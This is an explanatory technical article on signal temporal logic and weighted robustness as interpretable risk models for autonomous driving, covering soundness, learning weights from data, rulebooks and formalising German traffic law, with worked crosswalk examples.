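# Interpreting learned risk models through expert rules and temporal logic

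## Rules, temporal logic and the numbers attached to them

Some computer models score how risky a behaviour is by checking it against rules written by experts. These models learn only the numbers attached to the rules, either from recordings of people doing the task or from people's choices between two behaviours. They are appealing because people can read the rules, whereas they can rarely read the numbers inside an ordinary neural network. The learned numbers are harder to interpret than the rules, and what people can conclude from them depends on how the rules are turned into a score.

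An expert might give two rules for a car nearing a crosswalk while a pedestrian is crossing: keep the gap to the pedestrian at least 2 m and the speed at most 8 m/s (about 29 km/h). Engineers translate such rules into a formal language so that they can apply them to sensor readings in a way that anyone can check by hand. The usual choice is signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. Older temporal logics describe sequences of discrete states, such as the steps of a computer program, whereas STL describes signals, which are records of measured quantities over time. In this example, the signals are the gap and the speed.

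### From rules to formulas

The smallest part of an STL formula is a predicate, an inequality on a measured quantity. The crosswalk rules contain two, "gap ≥ 2" and "speed ≤ 8", and the constants 2 and 8 are their thresholds. A predicate holds or fails at a single moment, so a rule about a whole drive also needs operators. "And", "or" and "not" combine conditions; "always", "eventually" and "until" spread them over a time window. For the next five seconds, the two rules together become:

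always[0, 5] (gap ≥ 2 and speed ≤ 8)

Other requirements at the same crosswalk need different operators. "Come nearly to a stop within five seconds" becomes eventually[0, 5] (speed ≤ 0.1). "Exceed 3 m/s only while the pedestrian is at least 6 m away" becomes always[0, 5] (gap ≥ 6 or speed ≤ 3). "Until" is the least intuitive operator. The formula (speed ≤ 3) until[0, 3] (gap ≥ 6) holds if the gap reaches 6 m within the next three seconds and the speed stays at or below 3 m/s until then. If the gap does not reach 6 m in that time, the formula fails, no matter how slowly the car moves. An expert who says "go slowly until she is clear" probably does not mean to guarantee that the pedestrian will be clear within three seconds.

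Formulas can also be nested. In a later article on monitoring, the same two authors give an example from circuit simulation in which, whenever a trigger rises, the size of a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. Expressing this takes an "always" inside an "eventually" inside another "always". Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people easily understand the natural-language description of an STL formula. Their own formulas came from a search program that looked for ways to make a simulated car fail, so their claim is about reading formulas, not about writing down what an expert knows.

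### Robustness

A drive either satisfies a formula or violates it, which is too coarse for a risk score. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, point out that a yes-or-no verdict on "x is at most c" treats a value just above c the same as a value far above c. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, show two signals that both satisfy the requirement that any drop below −10 be followed by a rise above 10 within two time units. One satisfies it so narrowly that a little noise is enough to make the signal violate it.

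Robustness replaces the true-or-false verdict with a number that is positive when the formula is satisfied and negative when it is violated. The size of the number is the margin. For a predicate, the number is the difference between a value and a threshold. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives it as value minus threshold for "at least" and threshold minus value for "at most". The operators then combine these margins.

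| Operator | When it holds | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| not | the part fails | the part's robustness with its sign reversed |
| and | every part holds | minimum over the parts |
| or | at least one part holds | maximum over the parts |
| always | the part holds at every moment in the window | minimum over the window |
| eventually | the part holds at some moment in the window | maximum over the window |
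| until | the second part holds at some moment in the window, and the first part holds up to then | for each moment, the smaller of the second part's robustness there and the first part's lowest robustness up to then; then the maximum over the window |

Suppose the gap at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds is 4, 5, 7 and 8 m, and the speed is 2, 2, 2 and 6 m/s. Under the "until" formula above, the gap margins are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the speed margins are 1, 1, 1 and −3. At two seconds, the gap margin and the lowest speed margin so far are both 1, so the value for that moment is 1. No other moment has a higher value, so the robustness is 1. The higher speed at three seconds does not lower the robustness, because the gap was already large enough at two seconds.

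We can apply the two original rules to two drives. In drive A, the smallest gap is 5 m and the top speed is 7 m/s. In drive B, the car passes closer but more slowly, with a smallest gap of 3.5 m and a top speed of 5 m/s.

| Drive | Gap margin | Speed margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 − 2 = 3 | 8 − 7 = 1 | 1 |
| B | 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 1.5 |

Both drives keep both rules, and B scores as safer. A's score comes entirely from the speed rule at the moment of top speed, and B's from the gap rule at the moment of closest approach. The predicate that determines the score at that one moment is the critical predicate. Nothing else about the drive affects the score. If driver A had kept 10 m from the pedestrian instead of 5 m, the score would still be 1. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, call this limitation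 "locality", meaning that robustness depends on a single instant, and "masking", meaning that the less extreme parts of the formula contribute nothing. The comparison also treats metres and metres per second as the same unit, which nothing in the two rules justifies.

Robustness does carry a guarantee, which Donzé and Maler restate from Fainekos and Pappas. If a formula's robustness is r, the verdict stays the same under any disturbance that shifts every predicate's margin by less than r at every moment. Drive B would still satisfy the formula if every gap reading were wrong by up to 1.4 m and every speed reading by up to 1.4 m/s. Fainekos and Pappas also prove that the step-by-step calculation can understate the disturbance a signal tolerates. For example, no disturbance can break the formula "gap ≥ 2 or not (gap ≥ 2)", yet at a gap of 3 m the calculation returns only 1.

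Robustness does not reflect when a car meets a requirement within the time allowed. Two cars that must nearly stop within five seconds get the same robustness if they reach the same lowest speed, even if one takes one second and the other takes five. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events could shift earlier or later without changing whether the requirement is met.

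### Soundness

A robustness measure is sound if a positive value means that the drive satisfies the formula and a negative value means that the drive violates it. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, state this property with strict inequalities, so a value of zero implies neither result. They need to exclude zero because a formula and its negation can both have a robustness of 0. For example, this happens if the formula requires a 2 m gap and a speed within the limit, and the car's smallest gap is exactly 2 m while its speed is well within the limit.

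The minimum and maximum rules are sound, but some smooth approximations of them are not. Researchers have used these approximations because smooth functions are easier to optimise. One replaces the minimum of margins x₁, …, xₙ with −(1/β) ln(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ)), which gets closer to the true minimum as β increases. Mehdipour and colleagues note that earlier work lost soundness by using such approximations. With β = 1, a drive with margins of 0.5 on both crosswalk rules scores about −0.19. The negative sign indicates a violation, although the car broke neither rule.

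### Thresholds, time windows and weights

A model can learn three kinds of number from data without changing the wording of a rule. In *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012) distinguish two of them: thresholds, which they call magnitude parameters, and the bounds of time windows, which they call timing parameters. They ask whether raising each parameter makes the formula easier or harder to satisfy. Raising the minimum gap from 2 m to 3 m makes the crosswalk formula harder to satisfy and cuts drive B's robustness from 1.5 to 0.5; at 4 m, drive B violates the formula. Raising the speed limit makes the formula easier to satisfy. Lengthening the time window makes an "always" requirement harder to satisfy and an "eventually" requirement easier.

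Their method takes recorded behaviour and computes every combination of parameter values under which the recordings satisfy the formula. With the window fixed, drives A and B satisfy it for any minimum gap up to 3.5 m combined with any speed limit from 7 m/s upwards. That range includes the expert's 2 m and 8 m/s, but also 1 m and 20 m/s. Asarin and colleagues describe this as learning from positive examples, because the recordings contain only behaviour that occurred, with no examples of impossible behaviour. They therefore find it natural to look for the tightest values that still fit, here 3.5 m and 7 m/s. Both drives score exactly 0 at those values, which illustrates the conflict they note between a tight formula and a robustly satisfied one. A threshold learned this way describes the most extreme behaviour recorded, which need not be the limit an expert would set. Experts' limits are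 also open to question, because the constants in formulas often come from guessing and estimation, as Donzé and Maler remark.

The third kind of number is a weight, a positive number that changes how much one part of a formula influences the robustness of the whole. STL with weights is called weighted STL (wSTL, or WSTL in some papers). *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which setting every weight to 1 gives plain STL. Changing a threshold or a window can turn a satisfying drive into a violating one, but changing a weight can't, because multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Weights can only change how drives rank within the satisfying group or within the violating group.

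### Two senses of priority

The literature often describes weights as priorities. According to *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025), weighted STL is meant to represent "priorities and preferences". The word "priority" can mean at least two different things here.

One way to prioritize rules is to put them in a strict order. An expert who puts the gap rule first prefers any drive that keeps the 2 m gap to any drive that does not, and no reduction in speed can compensate for breaking the rule. *Risk-Awareness in Learning Neural Controllers for Temporal Logic Objectives* (Hashemi, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses this type of order, giving hard STL safety constraints priority over softer performance goals.

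The other is a trade-off rate. An expert might accept half a metre less gap in return for 2 m/s less speed, which is a rate of 4 m/s per metre. Unlike a strict order, a rate has units and a size. Mehdipour and colleagues interpret weights in roughly this way. In one of their examples, a signal must stay above 1 during one period (weight 4) and below 3 during another (weight 2), and they take the weights to mean that the first requirement is twice as important. They use terms more narrowly than most, keeping "importance" for requirements that must all be met, as with "and" and "always", and "priorities" for alternatives, as with "or" and "eventually".

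Soundness means that no choice of weights can rank a signal that violates the formula above one that satisfies it, as Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues observe. This helps safety because a model cannot learn from a careless driver to prefer a forbidden manoeuvre to a permitted one. But soundness only ranks signals that satisfy the whole formula above those that break some part of it. It does not rank the gap rule against the speed rule. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a car on a two-lane road that must reach a target area within seven time steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked patch of road. No route does all three, so every route violates the formula, and choosing between leaving the lane and crossing the blocked patch requires a further judgement about which rule matters more.

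### Three separate questions

Claims that a rule-based model is interpretable conflate three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

In the crosswalk example, the formula explains the model's score. Anyone can take the readings from drive A, subtract, take the minimum to get 1, and identify the rule and the moment responsible. Whether the formula explains the score is a question only about the model, and we can check it with arithmetic.

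The formula may not match what the expert meant. The expert may have had in mind a gap that grows with speed, while an engineer may have chosen a fixed 2 m because it was simpler to write. The score would still follow from the formula, so the mismatch can only be found by asking the expert or finding other evidence of what they meant.

A learned weight may not reflect what the expert cares about. Li, DeCastro and colleagues (2022), in *Learning A Risk-Aware Trajectory Planner From Demonstrations Using Logic Monitor*, build a network called LogicRiskNet from temporal logic rules for a safe agent and fit its parameters to demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing the task. They write in the abstract that the network can explain which measures of risk are important to the human. This claim can be false even if the formula is right and the score is correct, because fitting picks weights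 that reproduce the recorded behaviour, and people may behave as they do for reasons that the rules leave out. Asking people to confirm the weights is not a simple remedy. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues infer weights from users' choices because end-users find weights hard to interpret, and an expert who cannot interpret a weight cannot confirm it.

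## How expert rules become a trainable risk model

Engineers build most rule-based risk models in the same few steps. They draw a formula as a tree, turn the tree into a sequence of calculations, smooth those calculations so that training works, fit thresholds or weights to data, and pass the score to a planner or a classifier. These details affect whether a weight can be read as a priority, because two definitions in use can rank the same two drives in opposite orders even when the weights are identical.

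### From a formula to a computation graph

The crosswalk formula always[0, 5] (gap ≥ 2 and speed ≤ 8) can be drawn as a tree with "always" at the top, "and" below it and the two predicates at the bottom. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) reverses the links of such a tree to get a computation graph, a diagram of which calculation feeds into which. Sensor readings go in at the predicates, and the score comes out at "always".

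Each step in the graph takes in and outputs a list of robustness values, one per moment. The table shows these lists for drive B. We filled in one reading per second to match the drive's smallest gap of 3.5 m and top speed of 5 m/s.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Speed (m/s) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Gap margin | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
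| Speed margin | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Output of "and" | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

"Always" then takes the minimum of the last row, which is 1.5. The calculation also provides the explanation, because this value comes from the gap rule, which is met at two seconds with 1.5 m to spare.

Leung and colleagues wrote their tool, stlcg, in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. Once a formula is expressed as a graph, PyTorch can use backpropagation to calculate how much a small change in any reading, threshold or weight would change the score. Backpropagation starts at the score and works backwards through the graph, multiplying rates of change. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the formula and at most with the square of the length of the recording.

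For drive B, raising the gap threshold by 0.1 m lowers the score by 0.1. A small change to the speed threshold has no effect, because the gap rule alone determines the minimum.

### Smooth minimum and maximum

A training program that uses the plain minimum can therefore adjust only one rule's numbers per drive, and the direction of adjustment jumps whenever a different predicate becomes critical. A smooth minimum spreads the adjustment across the rules. With the formula from the previous section, −(1/β) ln(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ)), the share for margin xᵢ is e^(−βxᵢ) divided by the sum of all such terms. Drive A's worst margins are 3 for the gap and 1 for speed. With β = 1, the speed rule gets 88% of the adjustment and the gap rule 12%. With β = 10, the gap rule's share is about two billionths, so the smooth minimum behaves almost exactly like the plain one.

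Mehdipour and colleagues approximate the maximum with (x₁e^(βx₁) + … + xₙe^(βxₙ)) / (e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ)), an average of the margins weighted towards the largest. Neither approximation exceeds the true value. Therefore, if "not" is applied only directly to predicates, a positive smooth score proves that the drive satisfies the formula, but a negative score doesn't prove a violation.

The smooth minimum of n margins can be lower than the true minimum by as much as ln(n)/β, which happens when all the margins are equal. Two rules checked at fifty moments produce 100 margins, so with β = 10 the error can reach 0.46. A car that held every margin at 0.4 would then get a negative score.

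Some modellers instead smooth the maximum with (1/β) ln(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ)), which overestimates the true value, a worse error for a safety score. Take the rule "gap ≥ 6 or speed ≤ 3" and a car that misses both alternatives by 0.5. With β = 1, the score is about 0.19, so the car passes even though it meets neither condition. Raising β shrinks both kinds of error but again concentrates the adjustment on one predicate. A modeller can also train on the smooth score and then recompute the final verdict with the plain minimum and maximum, which restores the verdict's soundness.

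Another option is to average the margins. In a second measure from Mehdipour and colleagues, "and" returns a weighted geometric mean of the margins if every part holds. If any part fails, it returns a weighted sum of the negative margins and ignores the positive ones. This definition guarantees the correct sign, and every margin counts towards the score of a drive that keeps all the rules. However, no single predicate determines the score, so explaining which rules affected it, and when, requires a list of contributions.

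### Two definitions of a weight

The general definition of weighted robustness by Mehdipour and colleagues doesn't fix one formula. It sets conditions that any formula has to meet for all positive weights: the result for "and" must have the same sign as the smallest part, and the result for "or" the same sign as the largest. Soundness follows by working up the tree from the predicates. They then give a weighted version of the ordinary minimum. For parts with robustness r₁, …, r_N and weights p₁, …, p_N, the robustness of "and" is

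the minimum over i of ((1/2 − p̄ᵢ) · sign(rᵢ) + 1/2) · rᵢ, where p̄ᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + … + p_N)

The normalised weight p̄ᵢ is the part's share of the total weight. The expression multiplies a satisfied part's margin by 1 − p̄ᵢ and a violated part's margin by p̄ᵢ. A heavily weighted part therefore has its positive margin cut the most, which makes it more likely to be the minimum, and its violations count for more. In their example with weights of 4 and 2, a signal that meets both parts by 0.25 scores 0.25 × 1/3, or about 0.08, and one that misses both by 0.25 scores −0.25 × 2/3, or about −0.17. The part with weight 4 sets the score in both cases.

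For "or", the two multipliers swap. "Always" and "eventually" work like "and" and "or" respectively, with a weight for each moment instead of each rule.

Karagulle and colleagues instead simply multiply each rule's robustness r by its weight w. The robustness of "and" is min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂), and that of "or" is max(w₁r₁, w₂r₂). If a car breaks a rule, a larger weight on that rule makes the score worse, as in the normalised version. But if the car keeps every rule, a larger weight on one rule increases its weighted margin, so that rule is less likely to be the minimum that sets the score.

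The table applies both definitions to drives A and B, with a weight of 2 on the gap rule and 1 on the speed rule.

| Definition | Drive A (margins 3 and 1) | Drive B (margins 1.5 and 3) | Safer drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | min(3, 1) = 1 | min(1.5, 3) = 1.5 | B |
| Normalised weights | min(3 × 1/3, 1 × 2/3) = 0.67 | min(1.5 × 1/3, 3 × 2/3) = 0.5 | A |
| Plain product | min(3 × 2, 1 × 1) = 1 | min(1.5 × 2, 3 × 1) = 3 | B |

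Drive A kept the wider gap, so an expert who cares twice as much about the gap would presumably expect the extra weight to help A. It does so only under the normalised definition. For two rules that the car keeps, the two definitions are the same formula with the weights swapped, apart from an overall scale. For "or", they disagree only when every alternative fails. A reader therefore can't interpret a weight of 2 in a published model without knowing which definition the model uses.

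The definitions also differ in when they are sound. The product is sound for any positive weights. The normalised formula halves the plain value when two rules have equal weights, and it is sound only while every normalised weight stays below 1. Dividing by a sum of at least two weights ensures this. For "always" in continuous time, however, Mehdipour and colleagues divide by an integral over the window, so the normalised weight can exceed 1. For example, equal weights over a half-second window give a normalised weight of 2 at every moment, which turns a margin of 1 into −1. Sampling time and normalising by a sum over at least two samples avoids the problem.

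### Fitting the numbers to data

Suppose a person judges drive A safer than drive B. Under the product definition with both weights at 1, the model scores A at 1 and B at 1.5, so it wrongly ranks B as safer. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. A common loss for comparisons is ln(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))), which falls as A's score rises relative to B's. A's score depends on the speed weight and B's on the gap weight, so each training step raises the speed weight and lowers the gap weight. With a step size of 0.2, two steps bring the speed weight to 1.23 and the gap weight to 0.66. The model then scores A at 1.23 and B at 0.98, which matches the person's judgment.

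The person chose the drive with the wider gap, and the gap weight fell by a third. Under the normalised definition, the same choice raises the gap rule's share, which has to exceed 0.6 before A comes first. Someone who looked only at the fitted numbers could draw opposite conclusions about what this person cares about, depending on the definition.

The same procedure works for larger formulas and for labelled recordings. In *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Yan and Julius (2021) build a neural network in which each neuron stands for one part of a formula and outputs how well the signal satisfies that part. Parts with higher weights have more influence on the result for the whole formula. The network is differentiable, so backpropagation can fit it to data. A formula with a weight for every moment of every window has many weights, so Yan and Julius add two ways to reduce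 their number. They trained the network on sensor data from an office to predict whether the room was occupied.

Chen, Lu and colleagues let training determine more of the formula. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with Temporal Logic Neural Network*, arrange their network in five layers:

1. The first layer passes on the signal.
2. The second subtracts a learned threshold from a function of the signal, which makes a predicate.
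3. The third applies "always", "eventually" or a nested pair of the two over a learned time window.
4. The fourth has one "and" neuron and one "or" neuron.
5. The fifth joins those two outputs with another "and".

A small network inside the third layer learns the time window. It outputs two numbers, which the program rounds to whole time steps to get the window's start and end. Because a tiny change in a number almost never changes its rounded value, rounding gives no signal for how to adjust the network. Chen and colleagues therefore replace rounding with a smooth staircase function during training. Another small network turns the window into weights for the individual time steps.

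Their "and" neuron also averages. If all M inputs are positive, it multiplies the terms 1 + wᵢrᵢ, takes the M-th root and subtracts 1. Otherwise, it averages only the weighted negative inputs. With both weights at 1, drive A scores √(4 × 2) − 1 ≈ 1.83 and drive B scores √(2.5 × 4) − 1 ≈ 2.16. A wider gap in drive A would now raise its score, which would not happen under the plain minimum.

Chen and colleagues chose to have the network learn the formula's structure as well as its parameters, because they think relying on experts for the structure is too conservative for complex modern equipment. The network can then find patterns that no expert thought of. But a weight on a pattern that no expert stated can't be an expert's priority, even if the formula describes the network perfectly.

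### From a score to a plan

A planner can use the score directly. Mehdipour and colleagues have a controller maximise weighted robustness minus a penalty for control effort, while keeping robustness above a set minimum. In their simulation, a robot must visit region A or region B within ten steps, then reach region C by step 20, while avoiding an unsafe square and staying inside a boundary. A and B lie symmetrically about the starting direction. The optimised path goes through A when A has a weight of 2 and B has a weight of 1, and through B when the weights are reversed.

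Weights can also decide between plans when none satisfies the formula. On the two-lane road from the previous section, one route crosses the blocked patch and the other leaves the lane, and each has an unweighted score of −2/8 for the rule it breaks. The routes tie under equal weights, but the route that leaves the lane scores better when avoiding the blocked patch has a higher weight. In both examples the designers chose the weights, so the results show that weights can implement a known preference, which is easier than recovering an unknown one from behaviour.

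*FLoRA* (2025) instead leaves the planning to a separate program that proposes several trajectories, and uses the logical score only to choose among them. Its Scoring Logic Network learns temporal logic rules from human driving in the nuPlan dataset, then uses them to score each candidate. As in the bearing network, the rules come from data rather than experts.

LogicRiskNet instead applies its rules to the other road users. In *Learning a Risk-Aware Trajectory Planner from Demonstrations Using Logic Monitor*, a differentiable monitor checks the surrounding agents against rules for a safe agent and turns the result into a measure of risk, which the controlled vehicle uses in planning. For example, if a formula required a neighbouring car to stay in its lane, a car drifting over the line would raise the risk, and the planner could leave that car more room.

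LogicRiskNet is trained through inverse optimal control. Ordinary optimal control starts from a cost, such as a mixture of travel time, discomfort and risk, and finds the trajectory that minimises it. Inverse optimal control starts from trajectories that people drove and looks for a cost under which those trajectories would be good choices. Typically, the program plans a trajectory with its current cost, compares the plan with the person's drive, and adjusts the parameters to bring the two closer. With LogicRiskNet, these parameters include those attached to the formulas.

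The weights have to be inferred indirectly, because the training data show where people drove but not how risky each situation was. Fitting has to attribute each choice to risk or to something else in the cost. A driver who keeps well back from a lorry might fear that it will brake suddenly, or might want to see the road ahead. If the cost has no term for visibility, fitting can attribute the whole distance to risk. A later journal article on the same approach, *Learning an interpretable logic monitor for risk-aware and socially-compliant trajectory planning* (2025), assumes that people manage risk by attending to the nuances of a task. The formulas would have to capture those nuances before fitting.

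### Adding rules up

Weighted STL scores a drive by its worst margin or by some average of margins. Additive models instead attach a fixed amount to each rule and sum the amounts. The classic example is the Markov logic network, a probability model built from weighted logical rules. The probability of a situation is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the rules that hold in it, counting each rule once for every set of objects for which it holds.

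For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a drive was dangerous, the sum becomes a log-odds: the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". A crosswalk model might have

log-odds of danger = −3 + 2 (if the gap rule is broken) + 1 (if the speed rule is broken)

This gives a probability of about 5% if the car keeps both rules, 12% if it breaks only the speed rule, 27% if it breaks only the gap rule, and 50% if it breaks both. In the model, the weight of 2 means that breaking the gap rule multiplies the odds of danger by e², or about 7.4, whether or not the car also breaks the speed rule.

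The model also has no masking, since each broken rule changes the total. This is an advantage if risks accumulate, but it can conflict with a strict order, because breaking three minor rules with a weight of 1 each outweighs breaking the gap rule. In this form, the model also loses the margin, so a gap of 1.9 m counts the same as a gap of 0.1 m. It lacks anything like soundness, because a car that breaks only the gap rule has a log-odds of −1, which makes the drive more likely safe than dangerous under the model.

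Temporal logic point processes apply the same idea to events in time. They model an event's rate, meaning how often it tends to happen at a given moment, and each rule adds its weight to the rate or to the logarithm of the rate. Suppose a driver brakes hard 0.1 times per minute on average, and the rule "the gap was below 2 m in the last five seconds" has a weight of 0.4 on the rate. The rate is then 0.5 per minute while the rule applies. The explanation includes a time because the rate changes whenever a rule starts or stops applying. But the weight describes how often hard braking follows a small gap, whereas an expert might rank the gap rule first even where hard braking is rare.

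### Putting rules in order

Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019, explicitly rank rules by priority. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) restates the original definition before extending it. Each rule is a function that measures how much a drive violates it, with 0 for full compliance. For any two rules, either one outranks the other, they rank equally, or they are not comparable. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranking rule on which it does better.

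Each rule can have its own scale of violation, such as the squared speed of an impact for collisions and metres of deviation for lane keeping. If the rules are strictly ranked, there is no need to convert between these scales. Wongpiromsarn treats weighted scores as the case of this scheme in which all the rules have equal rank.

The extension deals with plans whose outcome depends on other people. Each rule gets a tolerance and a risk measure, such as the expected or worst-case violation. The rule's violation is then the amount by which the risk exceeds the tolerance, or 0 if it doesn't. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on a pavement 25 m ahead. Avoiding collisions outranks lane keeping, which outranks both traffic flow and comfort, and those two are not ranked against each other. Slowing down makes pedestrians more likely to step out, because they may think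 the car is giving way.

| Manoeuvre | Chance that someone steps out | Collision violation if so | Expected collision violation | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | none |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | traffic flow 1.77 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | traffic flow 15, comfort 12.25 |
| Hold speed, move 1 m aside | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | lane keeping 1 |

Slowing gently softens an impact but has almost eight times the expected collision violation of holding speed, because it makes an impact more likely. The best manoeuvre depends on the risk measure and the tolerances. If the collision rule allows a 0.1% chance of a collision, holding speed is best, because it violates no other rule. With a stricter limit, braking is best if the lane rule allows less than 1 m of deviation, and moving aside is best otherwise. If the collision rule uses the worst case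 with a tolerance between 175 and 225, slowing gently is best.

Any of the four manoeuvres can rank first under the same order of rules, depending on the tolerances. An explicit order shows one sense of priority without any fitting, but someone still has to choose the tolerances, which can matter as much as the order. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no manoeuvre is best for everyone, and notes that this fits earlier evidence from preference data that people disagree about good driving.

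Rulebooks make it possible to explain a plan by comparing it with alternatives. Wongpiromsarn proves that if an alternative carries less risk than the optimal plan under one rule, then in some circumstances with nonzero probability, the optimal plan does better under a rule that does not rank below that one. For example, when slowing gently is the optimal plan, it is worse than holding speed for traffic flow but better for avoiding collisions in the case where someone steps out regardless of what the car does.

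A method can also combine a priority order with weights. Karagulle and colleagues build a priority order of traffic-rule formulas into their learning method, which uses weighted STL, so the order doesn't have to result from the fitted weights.

### One drive under each model

In a third drive, C, the car passes within 1.5 m of the pedestrian at two seconds and never exceeds 5 m/s. It breaks the gap rule by 0.5 m and meets the speed rule with 3 m/s to spare. In the table, the weighted STL models use a weight of 2 for the gap rule and 1 for the speed rule. The additive model is the one above, and the rulebook ranks the gap rule first.

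| Model | Result for drive C | Explanation | What holds by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain STL | −0.5 | gap rule, at 2 s, 0.5 m short | the sign matches the verdict |
| Normalised weights | −0.33 | gap rule, at 2 s, 0.5 m short | the sign matches the verdict, while every share is below 1 |
| Plain product | −1 | gap rule, at 2 s, 0.5 m short | the sign matches the verdict |
| Smooth minimum, β = 1, over each rule's worst margin | −0.53 | 97% gap rule, 3% speed rule | a positive score proves that the drive satisfies the formula |
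| Additive log-odds | −1, or 27% | the broken gap rule added 2; no moment or margin | each rule's contribution is separate and visible |
| Rulebook | gap violation 0.5 | worse than any drive with a smaller gap violation | no lower-ranking rule can compensate |

The weighted results of −0.33 and −1 come from the same half-metre margin. Anyone who wants to know how close the car came needs the unweighted margin, because the weighted number does not measure distance.

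Weights can also change which rule explains a score. Drive A has 3 m to spare on the gap and only 1 m/s to spare on speed, so under plain STL the speed rule explains its score. Under the normalised definition with weights of 4 and 1, the scaled margins are 0.6 for the gap and 0.8 for speed, so the gap rule becomes the explanation. This correctly describes how the model reached its score, but how well it describes the danger depends on whether 4 to 1 was the right ratio.

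### Formulas as concepts and as later descriptions

Some models use many formulas as features instead of combining a few expert rules into one score. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025) call such formulas concepts in *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics*. Their program generates formulas at random from a grammar and keeps those that behave differently enough from the ones it already has. For a new recording, it computes the robustness of every formula and gives the most attention to those with the highest values. It then combines this attention with how unusual each value would be for the other classes. To produce an explanation, the program simplifies the most influential formulas, adjusts their thresholds and joins them with "and", so the explanation can differ from the formulas that produced the prediction. The attention step would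 also need rethinking for risk, because a broken rule is usually more important than a satisfied one. At the basic setting, a formula satisfied by a margin of 2 gets about 55 times the attention of one violated by the same margin. Ferfoglia and colleagues mention competitive early results but describe their main experiments as planned.

Engineers can also fit a weighted formula to an existing policy, such as a neural network that drives a car. They record the policy's drives, collect other drives for comparison, and train a weighted STL network to tell the two sets apart. The resulting formula describes the policy, but the policy doesn't use it. Soundness therefore covers only whether a recorded drive satisfies the formula, and the policy may break the formula on its next drive. The weights also depend on the comparison drives. If all the drives in both sets stay below 8 m/s, the speed rule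 doesn't help separate them and can get almost no weight, even though the policy never breaks it.

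## How rules are obtained from experts

Experts rarely state their rules as formulas, so engineers have to derive the formulas, mainly by codifying laws, interviewing specialists, asking people to judge examples, or having a language model translate ordinary sentences. Each method leaves part of the formula for someone else to fill in, and a number an engineer chose is not evidence of the expert's priorities.

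### Codifying traffic law

With traffic law, legislators and courts have already written the rules down. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, took rules for German motorways from the national road traffic regulations (the StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, and consulted lawyers. They describe four steps:

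1. Collect the legal sources that bear on the rule.
2. Restate the rule as a precise sentence in ordinary language, including when it applies.
3. Define the predicates and functions that the sentence needs, such as whether two vehicles share a lane.
4. Combine them into a formula that matches the sentence.

The second step uses ordinary language so that lawyers can check the rule without reading logic.

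Their first rule comes from section 4(1) of the StVO, which covers both the distance to the vehicle ahead and when a driver may brake. They split it into two rules. The distance rule requires a car to stay far enough behind the vehicles in its lane to avoid a collision even if they suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the car has a set time, t_c, to restore it. In simplified notation, the formula is

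always ((the other vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and did not cut in during the last t_c seconds) implies (the car keeps a safe distance))

The original is written in metric temporal logic, which has time windows like STL but combines statements that are either true or false. "Keeps a safe distance" is one of these statements, so a separate calculation has to determine how many metres are safe.

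German law sets no fixed number. According to Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, whose team included robot-law researchers, the legal test is whether the following vehicle could stop behind the one in front after an unexpected emergency stop. That depends on the road surface, both speeds and, for human drivers, the response time. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks a language model's driving decisions against formal rules, turns the test into an equation:

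safe distance = v²/(2a) − v₀²/(2a₀) + v·t

Here v is the car's speed, a is its strongest braking and t is its reaction time, while v₀ and a₀ are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead. The first two terms give the difference between the braking distances, and the last term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. The table shows the result when both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the car can brake at 8 m/s², with illustrative values for t and a₀.

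| Reaction time | Braking of the vehicle ahead | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 8 m/s² | 12 m |
| 0.4 s | 10 m/s² | 23 m |
| 1.5 s | 8 m/s² | 45 m |
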